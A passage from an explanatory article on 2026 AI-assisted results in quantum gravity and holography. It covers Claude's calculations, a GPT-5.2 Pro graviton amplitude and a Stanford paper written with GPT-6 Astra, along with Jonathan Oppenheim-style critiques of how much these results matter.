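Both of Claude's results concern idealised spacetimes. The first requires negative vacuum energy, exact supersymmetry, an infinite number of colours and a five-dimensional sphere as large as the AdS space. The second concerns a spacetime with one fewer dimension of space than our universe. Our universe has no AdS-like boundary on which physicists could place a dual theory, and they have not agreed on a holographic description of our universe. As Elia notes, neither result provides a theory uniting general relativity with quantum mechanics.

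String theory is the approach the first result affects directly, because the gauge theory is dual to strings. It has a good record on black hole entropy in idealised cases. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa counted the microscopic arrangements of certain supersymmetric black holes and obtained an entropy of exactly A/4. But string theory has not produced a confirmed description of our universe.

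Loop quantum gravity instead quantises the geometry of space, so areas and volumes come in discrete steps. Oppenheim calls it the best-developed approach of its kind and says recovering general relativity from it has long been the main open problem. Asymptotic safety, which Steven Weinberg suggested in the 1970s, keeps ordinary quantum field theory. The proposal is that the strengths of gravity's interactions settle at fixed values at very high energies, so a finite number of measurements determines the infinitely many constants.

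Claude's calculation of b has no bearing on loop quantum gravity or asymptotic safety. The spinless bound is slightly more relevant, because its proof does not assume string theory. If either approach produced a complete theory of three-dimensional AdS space with a CFT on its boundary, that theory would have to obey the bound. The bound implies nothing about four-dimensional spacetime.

### Other AI work on gravity in 2026

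In March 2026, physicists working with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro derived a formula for how gravitons scatter when one has the opposite handedness to all the others. In the simplest approximation, which leaves out loops, the amplitude for this scattering is non-zero for special alignments of the momenta, though physicists had usually taken it to be zero. These alignments are possible only if the momenta are complex numbers or spacetime has two directions of time. Like Claude's results, the formula is a definite answer within an established theory. Because it involves no loops, it doesn't address the infinities of quantum gravity.

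A paper of 25 November by Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford, had a far larger aim: it proposed a quantum theory of gravity in four dimensions without matter. He credited GPT-6 Astra with help on the calculations. Imperatrice (2026), in *Einstein, mécanique quantique et trous noirs*, reports that Chandrasekaran developed part of the proofs over months of discussion with the model. Antipov (2026), in *GPT-6 против Claude*, puts the amount of text at 400 million tokens.

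*Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), a post on the physics blog atdotde, consists largely of a conversation in which Claude explains the paper. The proposal describes a causal diamond, the region of spacetime between the future light cone of one event and the past light cone of a later one. It records the gravitational field on the cones instead of on a slice of space, because Einstein's constraints are easier to solve there, and then quantises what remains. The blogger first asked how one can choose a diamond before knowing the geometry that defines the light cones. Claude answered that the paper fixes only how the pieces of the boundary connect, and lets each possible geometry determine its own cones. The claimed results include finite amplitudes, a finite number of independent states in a diamond of limited size, and an entropy of A/4. The blogger concluded that important issues remained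 before anyone could declare success.

Oppenheim was more severe. He finds the classical part sound but objects to nearly everything built on it:

- There are several ways to solve the constraints first and quantise afterwards, and they probably lead to different quantum theories.
- The paper takes the central symmetry of general relativity, the freedom to relabel points of spacetime, as an axiom and does not show that any theory satisfies its axioms.
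- It obtains the entropy from an older indirect argument without counting arrangements. The proof that the number of states is finite already assumes a finite total.
- The argument for recovering general relativity relies on an energy operator that the paper never constructs.

He also had a group of Claude agents compile known obstacles to this type of quantisation and check the paper against each. They judged that, of 21 obstacles, the paper solves one minor one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim did not check every detail of their assessment. He works on a rival approach, in which spacetime stays classical and evolves partly at random, so he has no stake in the success of quantised gravity. But his objections are specific enough for others to check, and the circular step in the entropy argument would be a serious problem whichever approach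 one favours.

Claude's two results answer questions about N=4 super-Yang-Mills and the modular bootstrap, which were precisely defined before Claude started, so the sign of b and the value of the bound each have one correct answer. Chandrasekaran's paper instead proposes the theory itself, and nobody can check its predictions until someone shows that the theory exists. Oppenheim points out that a proof checker can verify a mathematical argument but that physics has no equivalent.

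### How much the results matter

Before these results, Aharony and colleagues hoped to interpret deconfinement in general as the formation of a black hole in a dual string theory. The negative b makes that easier in the theory where physicists understand the duality best, because the interpretation doesn't require an unfamiliar stable black hole there. Perlmutter had called the limit on the first level "the flagship question of the modular bootstrap program", so its spinless form is a natural first target.

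There are also good reasons to be less enthusiastic about the results. Results in related theories had already made a negative b the natural guess, and the calculation used a method from 2003 and introduced no new principle. Perlmutter argues that bootstrap limits valid for every CFT are of limited use for understanding black holes, because the theories that reach those limits may be highly structured exceptions. He wrote this a month before Claude's result, but his argument applies to an exact limit as much as to an approximate one.

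Nine days after Anthropic's announcement, Oppenheim answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI has come for quantum gravity. He was judging the Stanford paper, but his three tests for a candidate theory also show how far Claude's results are from being one. A candidate must give the right black hole entropy by counting states, respect the symmetry of general relativity and reduce to general relativity at large scales. Claude's results answer questions within theories that other people had already built, so the tests apply to those theories instead. N=4 super-Yang-Mills does well on the tests at large λ. At small λ, where Claude worked, the third test can't be applied because there is no smooth spacetime.
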